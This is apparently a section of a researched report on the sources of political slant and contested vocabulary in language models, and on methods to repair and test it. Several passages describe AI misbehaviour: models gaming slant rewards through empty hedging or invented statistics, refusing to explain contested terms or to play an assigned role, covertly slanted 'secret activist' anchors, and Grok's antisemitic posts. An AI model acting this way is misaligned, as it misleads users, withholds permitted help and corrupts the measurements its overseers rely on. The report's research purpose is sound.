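A model could also match its training text because both match what the public thinks. Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?*, tested this with 32 US Supreme Court cases on issues such as abortion, voting rights and the death penalty. For each case, between 1,500 and 2,158 Americans had said whether they agreed with the court. They asked eight models the same questions, 30 times per case, and searched five large text collections for documents about each case. Llama 3 70B then rated how strongly each document supported the ruling.

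OLMo's answers correlated at 0.63 with the positions in Dolma, the collection it was trained on, so Dolma's positions account for about 40 percent of the variation in OLMo's answers. GPT-4o and both versions of OLMo matched three of the collections significantly better than they matched Democrats, Republicans or the public as a whole.

The result does not hold for every model. Llama 3 70B had a correlation of 0.53 with a collection resembling its training text and 0.48 with Democrats, a difference that could be due to chance. T0, an older model, correlated significantly only with the public. GPT-4o's training text is secret, so its match with Dolma probably reflects how similar large web collections are. Another weakness is that Llama 3 70B, one of the models under study, also rated the documents. Its ratings had a correlation of 0.68 with human ratings on a sample of 80 documents.

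Xu and colleagues found no significant correlation between the models' positions on court cases and their post-training data, so the pretraining text is the more likely source of those positions. The finding may not apply to vocabulary, because the models chose between two options and wrote no analysis.

### How post-training can multiply a phrase

Two early studies, both from 2023, partly conflict on how post-training affects models' political leanings. Shangbin Feng and colleagues trained existing models further on politically slanted text to see how their leanings changed. Xu and colleagues cite that work as evidence that post-training shifts leanings relatively little. Shibani Santurkar and colleagues compared models' answers with Pew surveys and, according to *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (Fulay, Brannon and colleagues, 2024), found that base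 models tended to lean further right and moved left after fine-tuning.

Later base models don't fit the second pattern well. OLMo 3 already leaned left on most issues as a base model, and the six base models Rozado studied used phrases in proportions closer to the Democrats'. The 2023 models were trained on different text. Base models also answer survey questions erratically, so any measurement of their starting point is uncertain.

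If the people or models that write the example answers use "systemic racism" whenever a question concerns race, the assistant will learn to do the same. Rewards work differently. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, give the standard formula for the model that reward training approximates:

π_new(y|x) = π_base(y|x) × exp(β × r(x, y)) / Z

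Here π_base(y|x) is the probability that the model gives answer y to prompt x before reward training, and π_new(y|x) is the probability after it. The reward is r(x, y), β measures how strongly training favors high-reward answers, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose a model initially writes "systemic racism" in 5 percent of its answers about suspensions, answers with the phrase earn 0.1 more reward than otherwise equal answers, and β is 10. Training then multiplies the odds of using the phrase by e¹, or about 2.7, which raises its share to 12.5 percent. If answers with the phrase earned 0.1 less reward, its share would fall to 1.9 percent. If the model never wrote the phrase before training on rewards, no reward could make it appear. The final frequency thus depends on both the training text and the rewards, and it may be impossible to attribute it to either one alone.

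Under the formula that developers commonly use to turn raters' choices into rewards, a difference of 0.1 means that raters choose the answer with the phrase 52.5 percent of the time. That preference is too small for anyone reading the ratings to notice.

### Raters and overused words

Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, investigated why models overuse words such as "delve" and "intricate". They had the base and assistant versions of Llama 3.2 3B continue the first halves of 9,853 medical abstracts, then counted the words in the continuations. "Nuanced" appeared 0.6 times per million words in the base model's text and 51.4 times per million in the assistant's. In a sample of about two million words, this is a rise from one or two uses to about a hundred.

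They then recruited 400 people, mostly in Africa, to resemble the workers whom technology companies often hire as raters. The participants chose between two abstracts on the same subject, one with many of the overused words and one with few. They chose the abstract with more of these words in 52.4 percent of the 4,039 ratings that remained after exclusions for inattention.

The experiment makes raters' preferences a plausible cause, but one result is evidence against this explanation. Participants chose the wordier abstract only 46.6 percent of the time when it contained "nuanced", the word whose use had increased the most. Juzek and Ward suggest that readers may by then have recognized the word as typical of AI writing. The assistant version of Llama also learned from example answers, so preference training is not its only difference from the base version.

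The same design would work for contested terms, though no one appears to have used it that way. Raters from both parties would choose between two answers about suspensions, identical except that one says "systemic racism" and the other says "unequal treatment". If the raters preferred the plain wording but the finished model still used the contested term, their choices could not explain the model's use of it.

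### Preferences that come from the base model

A reward model that favors a term may not have learned to do so from raters. Developers usually build reward models, which predict how raters would score an answer, on top of existing language models. Christian and colleagues had ten widely used reward models, some built on Meta's Llama and others on Google's Gemma, score one-word answers to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Those built on Llama gave relatively high scores to words about achievement and independence, and those built on Gemma to words about relationships. In one pair from the same developer, trained on the same ratings, the Llama version scored "Freedom" highest and the Gemma version scored "Love" highest.

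The researchers found the same difference in the base models, and it persisted when they trained their own reward models on identical data. These words are not politically contested, but the experiment shows how a preference from the training text can be mistaken for the raters' preference. A developer who finds that a reward model favors "systemic racism" can train a second reward model from a different base model, using the same ratings. If the preference disappears, the ratings alone did not produce it.

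### Whether truthfulness training leans left

Fulay and colleagues tried to remove political preference from the ratings. They trained reward models of three sizes to prefer true statements to false ones, using four sets of facts: encyclopedia entries, school science, common misconceptions and simple facts that language models had generated. The models then scored 13,855 pairs of left-leaning and right-leaning statements, with both statements in a pair on the same topic. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model size and fact set, the left-leaning statements scored higher on average. Three existing reward models, trained on ordinary human preferences, also leaned left.

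Fulay and colleagues' results by topic fit poorly with the view that the facts themselves favor the left. *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (Hagendorff, 2025) argues that honest models must side with expert consensus on matters such as climate change and vaccines, and that right-wing positions conflict with it more often. But in Fulay and colleagues' regression for the truth-trained models, left-leaning statements were ahead by only 0.07 reward points on climate change, where scientific consensus is strong, and by 0.23 on labor unions, where support depends largely on values. On the death penalty, right-leaning statements were ahead by 0.15.

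Political content in the facts probably doesn't explain the lean, because the researchers found very little and removed it. They also considered whether a reward model could give right-leaning statements lower scores because of their style, for example if both false and right-leaning statements used "not" more often. A simple model that counts short word sequences would pick up such a pattern, but it showed a similar lean only on the generated facts.

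The lean could also come from the base models. Fulay and colleagues used Pythia, which was trained on The Pile, where Ceron and colleagues counted 2.55 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one. If left-leaning claims appear there more often in writing that resembles an encyclopedia or a textbook, a model that learns to reward textbook statements may also reward those claims. The test statements could be another source, because GPT-3.5 wrote them and may have made one side's more convincing. Retraining the reward models with the labels "true" and "false" shuffled would help to narrow down the source, because a lean that survived the shuffling could not come from learning to favor true statements.

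Whichever reading is right, a preference for true statements doesn't require contested terms, since a model can report the same findings in plain words.

### Written principles

When a grader model scores answers against written principles, such as Anthropic's traits, a principle can affect vocabulary even if it doesn't refer to word choice. A grader told to penalize harmful stereotypes might mark down an answer that uses "family breakdown", on the grounds that it blames Black parents, but not one that uses "systemic racism".

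Hagendorff generalizes this, claiming that alignment has to lean left because its principles stress harm and fairness and leave out values that conservatives rank highly, such as loyalty, authority and tradition. One of Anthropic's traits concerns respect for traditional values, so the claim that developers give models no instructions to honor tradition is too sweeping. Developers could also add the missing values, so their absence doesn't show that they are incompatible with harmlessness. To test a principle directly, a developer can replace "systemic racism" with "family breakdown" in half of a set of answers, then grade the whole set with and without the principle.

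### The outlook of the designers

People often blame a model's slant on the politics of the company that made it. The company may have told the model to favor a side, its staff may have treated their own vocabulary as neutral without thinking about it, or it may have hired raters who share one outlook. An instruction is written down, and anyone who can remove it can measure its effect. Unexamined choices are harder to find because nobody recorded them as political decisions. Labeling "affirmative action" as neutral, as in the earlier examples, may be one such choice. A company can test the effect of its choice of raters by having a politically different group rate the same answers.

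Designers make many choices when they filter training text, but Ceron and colleagues found that heavily and lightly filtered collections leaned in the same political direction. Filtering changed the strength of the positions on some issues. This suggests that, at least for the models in that study, the choices designers make after the training text is complete matter more than how they filter it.

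The best-known evidence about designers is *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*, by Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024; published in npj Artificial Intelligence in 2026). They asked 19 models to describe 3,991 politically relevant people in up to six languages, with plain prompts such as "Tell me about Edward Snowden." They then showed each description, in a new conversation, to the model that had written it and asked what the writer probably thought of the person. This method resembles ordinary use much more than a questionnaire does.

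Western models were relatively favorable to people associated with human rights, equality and minority groups. Chinese models were particularly critical of people opposed to the Chinese state. Among American models, Google's Gemini was more favorable to people associated with progressive values, while xAI's Grok was more favorable to people associated with national sovereignty and economic self-reliance.

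The design shows that models from different companies and countries differ, but it can't show that their creators' beliefs are the reason. The companies also use different training text, raters and instructions, and Buyl and colleagues state that they did not aim to identify causes. They also had no independent measure of the creators' beliefs. In an interview in Dolan (2026), *AI models tend to reflect the political ideologies of their creators*, the study's senior researcher, Tijl De Bie, compares the models with what people "commonly" perceive their creators' views to be.

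The study found that the models from OpenAI and Anthropic were closer to xAI's than to Google's, which few people would have guessed from the companies' reputations. The same model also expressed different views in different languages, although its designers were the same. The study measured approval of individuals, so a model that ranked as progressive could still seldom use the word "privilege".

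### Grok

Grok is the clearest case of a company openly trying to move a model away from the left. Hagendorff describes xAI's aim as an "anti-woke" alternative to other models. xAI publishes Grok's system prompts, and in July 2025 one of them included an instruction not to shy away from politically incorrect claims as long as they were well substantiated. xAI removed the line within days, after Grok had posted antisemitic messages on X. People mostly call a claim "politically incorrect" when it offends the left, though the instruction named no party and did not mention vocabulary.

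Measurements of Grok's lean partly fit the company's aim. On Khetan and Khetan's scale, which runs from −100 (right) to +100 (left), Grok's mean score was −7.8, while the other seven models scored between 19 and 39. Grok's scores varied so much across the 20 scenarios that its mean was not statistically different from zero. Its mean was about 23 points to the right of the balanced control text, which scored 15.5, and that gap is more than three times the standard error. However, American raters in 2025 saw xAI's models as the second most left-leaning, so a company's stated aim is a poor guide to how readers see its model's answers.

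None of these comparisons isolates the effect of the instructions, because Grok's training also differs from its competitors'. A proper test would put neutral questions to one version of Grok, with and without the relevant line in the system prompt, and count the contested terms from both political sides. If the counts were the same, any difference from other models would have to come from training or the rest of the prompt.

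### Counting the same words at every stage

If a model's developer keeps checkpoints, which are copies from each stage of training, an investigator can compare them directly by giving each one the same prompts and counting the same terms. Because base models don't reliably answer questions, each prompt should be the start of an article about school suspensions for the model to continue, as in Juzek and Ward's experiment. The table shows invented results, in unflagged uses per 1,000 continuations.

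| Checkpoint | "systemic racism" | "family breakdown" |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 40 | 20 |
| After example answers | 90 | 10 |
| After preference training | 95 | 9 |
| After final reward training | 94 | 9 |

This base model learned from its training text to use the left-coded term twice as often as the right-coded one. Training on the example answers raised the ratio to nine to one, and the later stages hardly changed it. The developer should therefore inspect the example answers first. If the base model had already shown a ratio of nine to one, the example answers would not be the source, though rewriting them might still help.

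A fixed list can miss substitutes such as "structural racism". To find them, the investigator can adapt a score that Christian and colleagues use to compare two models' probabilities for the next word:

score = ½(p + q) × (ln q − ln p)

Here p is the word's probability at the earlier checkpoint and q is its probability at the later one. If the probability of "systemic" after "Researchers attribute the gap mainly to" rises from 0.02 to 0.06, the score is 0.04 × 1.10, or 0.044. A word that rises from one in 100 million to one in a million grows far more in relative terms, but its score is almost zero because both checkpoints would almost never write it.

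No one appears to have published such counts for "intersectionality", "privilege" or similar terms. The closest work on politics is by Ceron and colleagues, who tested OLMo 3 at several training stages but measured its political positions rather than its word use. Juzek and Ward counted words, but only in scientific English and at two stages. In 2024 they wrote in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* that the information needed to separate the possible causes was not public, even for open models. Much of that information is now available for OLMo 3, whose checkpoints and data have been published.

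*Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) used OLMo 3.1 32B's checkpoints to trace a different bias, one towards harmless options. In the main test, the bias stayed flat from the base model through training on example answers, rose sharply during preference training and did not change afterwards. A related model trained for reasoning went through the same stages without acquiring the bias. Its preference data compared strong and weak reasoning, whereas the first model's data compared chat answers, so the content of the comparisons seems to matter more than the training method.

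Other biases may develop differently during training. In *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026), the small OLMo 2 1B model had an overall stereotype score of 59.1 percent after training on example answers and 59.9 percent after preference training. A score of 50 percent would mean no preference for stereotypes. An investigator therefore can't assume that contested terms enter at the same stage as some other bias.

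Checkpoints show when a word became more frequent, but not which data were responsible. To find out, the developer can repeat the suspected training stage twice, once without the example answers or rated pairs that contain the term, and once without the same number of other items chosen at random. Outsiders can do this with OLMo, but only the companies that develop Claude, GPT and Gemini have the checkpoints for those models.

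## Reducing slant and checking the repair

Only the company that trains a model can change the example answers or rewards used in training. Anyone else who finds slant has to change the instructions or edit the model's answers. Both methods are inexpensive and easy to undo, so even the company should usually try them before retraining. Any of these methods can reduce slant by making the answers worse, so whoever uses one should then check the answers for quality as well as slant.

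### Instructions

A user who wants a plain answer can add a sentence to the question, such as this invented example: "Use plain descriptive words, and if you need a term that one political side disputes, say who uses it and what the other side says." A company can put a fuller version in its system prompt.

> When you explain a social or political issue, state the findings in the plainest accurate words. If a term assumes a cause or a moral judgement that informed people on one political side reject, use it only if readers need to know that people explain the issue that way. Define it, say who uses it, and give any rival explanation that has serious evidence behind it. Apply this rule equally to "systemic racism" and "family breakdown". When you report what a source claims, keep the source's own terms and attribute them. When a user asks about a term, explain it fully. Do not hedge facts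 that nobody seriously disputes.

The last three sentences are there because a model that merely avoids contested terms may misreport its sources, decline to explain the terms or hedge everything. Naming two terms makes the rule concrete but could change how often the model uses them, so the company should test the prompt with and without the examples. Nobody appears to have published a test of instructions like these on contested terms.

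Research on Wikipedia's neutrality policy suggests that detailed rules help models a great deal. Sun, Xu and Li (2026), in *Beyond Similarity*, asked models to rewrite 107 sentences that Wikipedia editors had reported as breaking the policy. DeepSeek-V4 fixed 32.7 percent of them without rules, and 63.5 percent when given the policy as more than a hundred short rules, each pairing a condition with an action. Giving it only the rules that applied to each sentence, 21 on average, raised the figure to 68.2 percent. When the rules kept vague wording such as "when appropriate" and "improve the tone", the figure was 63.6 percent. The last two differences are about five sentences each and could be due to chance, but the gain from having rules at all is far too large to be explained that way.

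DeepSeek-V4 preserved less of the original content with the selected rules, scoring 4.13 out of 5, compared with 4.70 without rules. A smaller model, Qwen3-30B, scored 4.94 for preservation and a perfect 5 for fluency without rules, but it fixed only 6.5 percent of the sentences, probably because it left most of them almost unchanged. A high preservation score is therefore no evidence that a repair worked.

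When Phan and colleagues tested Anthropic's even-handedness instructions, Claude Opus 4.7's rhetoric became more balanced, but its helpfulness fell by a similar amount. The instructions require the model to end a persuasive text with opposing perspectives, while the helpfulness grader deducts points when opposing views take up much of an answer. Part of the fall may therefore reflect different assumptions about what users want. Someone who asks why suspension rates differ would probably welcome a rival explanation, but someone who needs a debate speech might not. The instructions don't mention terminology, so the result doesn't show how well a prompt aimed at contested terms would work.

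Telling a model to be neutral does not remove every leaning. *It's the humans, not the data* (2026) found that a version of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 still favored China when told to answer as neutrally as possible regardless of the countries involved. The model had to choose one answer to each question, so it may do better in prose, where it can describe both sides.

A slanted request can also work against the system prompt, and using a bigger model may not prevent this. *Inference-Time Mitigation of Adversarial Political Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) compared summaries by models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). A politically biased prompt reduced the quality of both models' summaries by a similar amount.

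A company can sometimes remove a political cue before the model sees it. CEA-List's *Analyzing and reducing political bias in large language models* describes a test in which models judged whether sentences were positive or negative about a politician. Replacing the real names with invented ones halved the political bias. Contested terms are harder to replace, because a user who asks about systemic racism usually wants an answer about that idea.

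### Editing the finished answer

A second pass corrects the model's answers without changing the model. A program first searches each answer for listed terms and their synonyms. A grader model then decides whether the answer uses the term or only mentions it, and whether it already flags the term. If a repair is needed, an editing model either defines and attributes the term or replaces it with a plainer phrase, and changes nothing else. A final check compares the claims in the two versions and restores the original if any claim has changed.

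The search comes first because models have been poor at finding bias without help. *Seeing Like an AI* (Ashkinaze, Guan and colleagues, 2024) tested three models, all now old, on an equal mix of biased Wikipedia edits and editors' corrected versions. The best result was 64 percent correct, compared with 50 percent for guessing. In ordinary use, where most answers are not slanted, most of the answers such a detector flagged would be sound. If 100 of 1,000 answers were slanted and the detector classified 64 percent of each kind correctly, it would catch 64 slanted answers and wrongly flag 324 others.

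The models also treated quoted or reported words as the writer's own. When one edit reported that an advertisement had called Barack Obama a hypocrite, GPT-4 marked the edit as biased because of the word "hypocrite". An editing system with this fault would remove "systemic racism" from an accurate summary of what a sociologist wrote.

GPT-4 did better at rewriting edits already known to be biased. It removed 79 percent of the words that Wikipedia's editors had removed, but those words made up only 37 percent of everything it removed. It changed about 14 words per edit on average, while the editors changed about 4. With the simpler of two prompts, an instruction to make only necessary changes raised the share of its removals that matched the editors' from 37 to 47 percent, but lowered the share of the editors' removals that it reproduced from 77 to 67 percent. In one case, GPT-4 replaced "noted",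 which described a photographer, with a longer phrase that was just as biased.

Newer tools still face a tradeoff between missing bias and damaging the text. For *UnBias-Plus*, Radwan, ElKady and colleagues (2026) trained two open models to find biased phrases, explain the problem and suggest replacements. On news texts, the smaller model found 85 percent of the biased words and the larger one 71 percent. But the smaller model made more needless edits and had a higher rate of invented content, 5.3 percent against 3.6 percent. Radwan and colleagues recommend their toolkit as an aid to human reviewers, not as a final authority on neutrality, which is sensible given those figures.

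Some tests of editing systems are too easy to pass. *AutoJourn* (2026) reports that its rewriting models reduced bias by 82 to 85 percent, but that figure is the drop in the bias probability assigned by the system's own detector. If the detector flagged "systemic racism" but not "structural racism", replacing the first term with the second would count as a large improvement.

### Changing words or changing the claim

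Feroz and Kunst (2026), in *Can AI Debias the News?*, tested whether softer wording makes a difference to readers. They took ten opinion headlines, with their subheadings, from the left-leaning broadcaster MSNBC and had OpenAI's o3-mini replace emotive words with milder synonyms. "Trump's new attack on the Civil Rights Act is a license to discriminate" became "Trump's new criticism of the Civil Rights Act is a permission to discriminate". The 176 conservative participants saw some headlines in their original form and others edited. They found the edited ones no less biased, no more trustworthy and no more complete.

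The example shows why the softer words may have achieved little. The new headline still presupposes that the policy permits discrimination. It is also less accurate than the original, because the article is about an executive order, which is an action, while "criticism" refers only to speech.

In a second experiment, o3-mini could restructure the sentences and was told to reduce emotional intensity and use a "conservative communication style". Conservatives then rated the headlines 0.37 points more trustworthy on a seven-point scale, and liberals' ratings rose by 0.16 points. The edited headline about civil rights described the policy as "viewed as permitting discrimination", which no longer states the accusation as fact but doesn't say who holds the view. The edits were also meant to suit conservative readers, which isn't the same as being fair to both sides.

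The deeper edits carried a greater risk to accuracy. When other conservatives compared the two versions of each headline, they reported a changed factual claim in 38.1 percent of judgements, compared with 24.0 percent for the word swaps. Some may have counted a change of tone as a change of fact. But in both experiments o3-mini had instructions to preserve all the facts, so edits still need to be checked even when the model has been given that instruction.

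Feroz and Kunst also had language models simulate each participant. With the word swaps, the simulated conservatives perceived 0.44 points less bias, while for real people the change was only 0.09 points and could have been due to chance. All six models they tested wrongly predicted that the swaps would work. A company that tests its edits only on simulated readers could approve a repair that has little or no effect on real ones.

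Comparing versions side by side can also mislead. Conservatives who saw both versions rated the word-swapped headlines as slightly less biased, but people who saw only one version of each headline did not. Ashkinaze and colleagues found that online workers preferred GPT-4's rewrites to the Wikipedia editors' for neutrality about 70 percent of the time, but those workers also saw the rewrites together, so the preference may not hold for people who see only one. Anyone testing how users will judge an edited answer should show each person only one version.

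### Training with traits or pairs of answers

Training changes what the model writes by default, so it doesn't have to be repeated for every answer as instructions and edits do. Anthropic has published seven political traits from Claude's training. One begins, "I do not generate rhetoric that could unduly alter people's political views", and another is that Claude should "present objective data without suggesting that the human needs to change their mindset".

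Traits like these can cover situations that nobody writing a list of words would foresee. But none of the seven traits mentions terminology, and one lists "abortion rights" as a controversial topic, a label that opponents of abortion avoid. Anthropic's published scores come from finished models that also had a system prompt, so they don't show how much the traits contributed.

A developer who wants to target contested terms directly can train on pairs of answers. *Inference-Time Mitigation* used a method of this kind, direct preference optimization, for political summaries. It makes a preferred answer more probable relative to a rejected one, without a separate reward model. For one pair, training tries to reduce this loss:

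loss = −ln σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where r(x, y) = β ln[π_new(y|x) / π_old(y|x)]

Here x is the prompt, y₁ is the preferred answer and y₂ is the rejected one. π_old is the probability the original model assigns to an answer, and π_new is the probability the model in training assigns to it. The constant β scales the comparison, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

Suppose the preferred answer is "some researchers attribute part of the gap to systemic racism" and the rejected one is "the gap reflects the systemic racism built into school discipline". Before training, π_new equals π_old, so both rewards are zero and the loss is ln 2, or 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the rejected one, and β is 0.1, the loss falls to 0.63.

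The model can learn from anything that separates the preferred answers from the rejected ones. If the preferred answers are always longer, it may just learn to write longer answers. If every pair concerns a left-coded term, it may learn to flag only those terms. The two answers in each pair should therefore match in length and content as far as possible, and half the pairs should concern right-coded terms.

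### Political Consistency Training

Phan and colleagues developed a method that rewards a model for both balance and helpfulness, and tried it on Qwen3-14B, a small open model from Alibaba. They started with about a thousand topics from Wikipedia's list of controversial issues and had a language model pick out roughly 500 with a clear left-right divide. From these they made about 1,000 training prompts. Half were requests to praise or criticize a particular position or person, such as "Tell me how good [position] is", and the other half were just "Tell me about [topic]".

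During training, the model writes several answers to each prompt and learns to favor those that score above the group's average. Gemini 3.1 Pro grades the answers. For requests for praise or criticism, it scores helpfulness from 0 to 5, and these scores correspond to rewards of −4, −2, −1, −0.5, 1 and 2. A refusal normally receives a reward of −2, and only a substantive answer with specific evidence receives a positive reward.

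The "Tell me about" prompts need a measure of balance. For each topic, Gemini first writes two anchor answers. In one it has instructions to act as a secret left-wing activist who appears neutral and makes no false claims, and in the other as a right-wing one. The grader then places the model's answer on a scale from 1, as slanted as the left anchor, to 5, as slanted as the right anchor. It also scores from 0 to 2 whether the answer has substance and reaches a real conclusion. The reward is:

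r = r_balance × r_substance

The first factor is 4 for an answer in the middle of the scale, 2 for one that leans somewhat and 1 for one that leans strongly. The second factor is 3 for a substantive answer with a conclusion, 1 for one that avoids taking a position and 0 for an empty one. The table compares the score from multiplying the two factors with the score from adding them.

| Answer | r_balance | r_substance | Product | Sum |
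|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced, with a conclusion | 4 | 3 | 12 | 7 |
| Somewhat slanted, with a conclusion | 2 | 3 | 6 | 5 |
| Balanced, but sits on the fence | 4 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Strongly slanted, with a conclusion | 1 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Balanced, but empty | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

Adding the scores would give an empty answer as many points as a strongly slanted but informative one, so the model could get 4 points every time by saying nothing. Multiplying them gives the empty answer zero. Multiplying also scores a somewhat slanted answer with a conclusion higher than a balanced one that reaches no conclusion, so the method tolerates some slant to avoid evasion.

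GPT-5.5, which took no part in the training, graded the results on Phan and colleagues' matched topics. Balanced rhetoric rose from 20.9 to 61.5 percent and helpfulness from 51.6 to 95.1 percent. Both final scores were higher than those of any frontier model in the main comparison. Three other graders scored the trained model between 45.2 and 59.8 percent for balanced rhetoric, so the improvement doesn't depend on using GPT-5.5 as the grader, but the size of the improvement does. On Anthropic's paired prompts, even-handedness rose from 82 to 98 percent.

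Part of the helpfulness gain reflects practice, because one of the test's five prompt forms, "Tell me how good [topic] is", was also used in training. But the model improved on unfamiliar forms too. On prompts that began "Argue that", helpfulness rose from 57.2 to 96.1 percent and balanced rhetoric from 20.2 to 60.5 percent. Its choices between policies also moved towards the center, from −8.1 to −5.0 on an axis that places Joe Biden at −9.4. The training didn't target those choices, so a developer who wants to change only a model's rhetoric should check for side effects like this.

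The reward has two weaknesses for analytical writing. First, full marks require an evaluative conclusion, which could push a model towards an unsupported verdict on the causes of the suspension gap. The grading instructions reduce this risk by allowing a qualified verdict. Second, the helpfulness grader rewards named statistics, dates and court cases but isn't instructed to check them, so a model could score higher by inventing some.

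The method also doesn't measure contested terms separately. A developer could add prompts such as "Why do suspension rates differ between Black and white students?" and multiply the reward by, say, 0.25 if the answer uses any contested term without flagging it. A balanced, substantive answer that used "systemic racism" without flagging it would then earn 3 points instead of 12.

### Whether the anchors mark the real middle

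Political Consistency Training treats the midpoint between two model-written answers, a left anchor and a right anchor, as balanced. Suppose readers from both parties rated the anchors on a scale from −10 (left) to +10 (right), and the left ones averaged −8 and the right ones +4. The midpoint would be −2, so the model would earn the highest reward for leaning slightly left. If the averages were −4 and +8, it would learn to lean right. The grader would score the model as perfectly balanced in both cases, because it measures balance against the same anchors.

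Phan and colleagues acknowledge that a trained model would inherit any such imbalance. They audited four models that could be used to generate anchors, checking whether each pair differed enough to be useful. Claude Opus 4.7 produced usable pairs for 100 percent of topics, Grok 4.3 for 99.4 percent, Gemini 3.1 Pro for 97.6 percent and GPT-5.5 for 44.6 percent. GPT-5.5 refused the right-wing role or slanted its answer the other way on 1.9 percent of topics, mostly ones about identity and race, where "privilege" and "intersectionality" are most likely to come up.

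The audit would catch anchors that are too similar, but not a mildly slanted left anchor paired with a strongly slanted right one. To test for this mismatch, researchers could have equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans write anchors for 50 topics, then regrade the same answers with those anchors. If the scores moved in one direction by more than chance would explain, the original anchors were off-center. Replacing Gemini's anchors with Claude's would be cheaper but would miss a slant that both models share. Phan and colleagues suggest human-written anchors but have not tried them.

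The midpoint between two anchors can be the wrong target even when the anchors are perfectly symmetrical. When the evidence favors one side, an answer halfway between two activists may make a well-supported finding sound doubtful. Phan and colleagues say that their method leaves consensus positions alone, but nothing in the reward protects them. The anchors may also share a contested term. If both took "the systemic racism built into school discipline" for granted and differed only over what to do about it, an answer that repeated the phrase could still fall exactly halfway between them.

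### How repairs go wrong

The original sentence in these invented examples is "The gap reflects the systemic racism built into school discipline."

| Failure | What the repaired model might write |
|---|---|
| Empty hedging | The gap is a complex issue on which many perspectives exist. |
| Same presupposition in new words | The gap reflects the structural inequity built into school discipline. |
| Lost accuracy | Unequal treatment explains 46 percent of the gap, and behavior explains the rest. |
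| Overcorrection | Activists blame what they call systemic racism, but the gap reflects the family breakdown that students bring into the classroom. |
| Refusal to explain | "Systemic racism" is a politically loaded term, so I cannot define it. |

The easiest way for a model to pass a test of slant is to hedge without saying anything, since a sentence that makes no claim can't favor anyone. Models are more likely to do this when a developer rewards balance alone or writes a prompt full of warnings. Developers can catch it by measuring helpfulness, provided the graders check whether the answer names any causes rather than whether it sounds careful.

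A word list can miss both "structural racism" and "structural inequity", and adding each new phrase helps only until the model uses another. Readers can catch such phrases by sampling answers that contain no listed terms and applying the negation check. For example, "The gap does not reflect the structural inequity built into school discipline" still assumes that the inequity exists.

The study behind the 46 percent figure also examined the sorting of students into different schools, so the rest of the gap can't simply be attributed to behavior. The inaccurate sentence does this, and it looks more informative than the original because it accounts for the whole gap. An editing model required to supply a rival explanation may give it more weight than the evidence allows. Checking only the facts that both versions share would miss this error, because the original never mentioned behavior.

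Overcorrection often starts with a list of penalized terms that come mostly or entirely from one side. Suppose a model writes the left-coded term "systemic racism" in 5 percent of its answers and the right-coded term "family breakdown" in 3 percent, and the developer penalizes only the first. If the penalty cut "systemic racism" to 1.9 percent, "family breakdown" would become the more common term. The total number of contested terms would have fallen, so a developer who tracked only the total would call the repair a success.

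Banning certain words can make a model refuse to explain them. Tests of which words the model uses by default won't reveal this, because their questions leave the terms out. The developer has to ask the model separately what intersectionality means, what its critics say, and what people mean by "gender ideology".

### An acceptance test

A company should set its limits before it sees any results, and test the repaired model on questions that nobody consulted while writing the instructions or training the model. The original model has to answer the same questions, because otherwise a change in the questions could look like an effect of the repair. The people and models that grade the answers shouldn't know which version wrote them.

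Suppose the company writes 500 questions without political cues and collects two answers to each. It adds 200 paired requests and 100 requests to explain a contested term, half of them about terms from each side. For accuracy, checkers pick one factual claim at random from the answers to each of the 500 questions and look it up. The company decides to accept the repair only if it meets all of these limits:

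- unflagged uses of each side's terms stay below 20 per 1,000 answers;
- the two sides' flagging rates differ by less than 10 percentage points;
- no other measure falls by more than 2 points.

These are the invented results.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Answers using a left-coded term | 150 | 60 |
| Share of those that flag it | 20% | 75% |
| Unflagged left-coded uses per 1,000 answers | 120 | 15 |
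| Answers using a right-coded term | 40 | 30 |
| Share of those that flag it | 70% | 80% |
| Unflagged right-coded uses per 1,000 answers | 12 | 6 |
| Paired requests treated evenly | 78% | 88% |
| Sampled claims that are correct | 94% | 88% |
| Questions answered helpfully | 90% | 89% |
| Requests to explain a term answered fully | 98% | 97% |

After the repair, the difference between the two flagging rates fell from 50 points to 5, and unflagged left-coded terms fell from 120 to 15 per 1,000 answers. But the number of correct claims also fell, from 470 to 440 out of 500, a drop of 6 points. The margin of error for that difference is 1.96 × √(0.94 × 0.06/500 + 0.88 × 0.12/500) = 0.035, or 3.5 points. Chance would not readily explain a drop that large, so the company should reject the repair.

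A single combined score would have hidden the problem. If the company averaged the overall flagging rate, paired balance, accuracy and helpfulness, the result would rise from 73 to 85 percent. An average also hid changes in real data when Phan and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.7. Adding Anthropic's instructions barely changed the average, from 51.8 to 51.6 percent, although rhetoric and helpfulness each shifted by more than 11 points in opposite directions.

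The figure for paired requests should also show which side the model favored. After the repair, the model treated 24 of the 200 pairs unevenly, which gives a score of 88 percent whichever side they favored. If 12 of them favored each side, the remaining unevenness is probably not political, but if 22 favored the right, the repair has overcorrected. An acceptance test should record which side each imbalance favors, as Phan and colleagues' grader does.

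Next, someone should read the 60 incorrect claims. If half of them come from summaries in which the model replaced a source's term, the company can add an instruction to keep and attribute sources' terms. For example, the model might have written that a paper found "racial disparities" when the paper had attributed them to systemic racism. If the errors were mostly invented statistics, the company would need to look at the rewards instead.

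The company needs a new set of questions to test the revised version, because it used the first set to design the repair. It also needs to check more claims for accuracy. With 500 claims per version, the test can detect a 6-point fall in accuracy but can't reliably distinguish a 2-point fall from no change. The checkers would have to look up about 1,100 claims per version to reduce the margin of error to 2 points.
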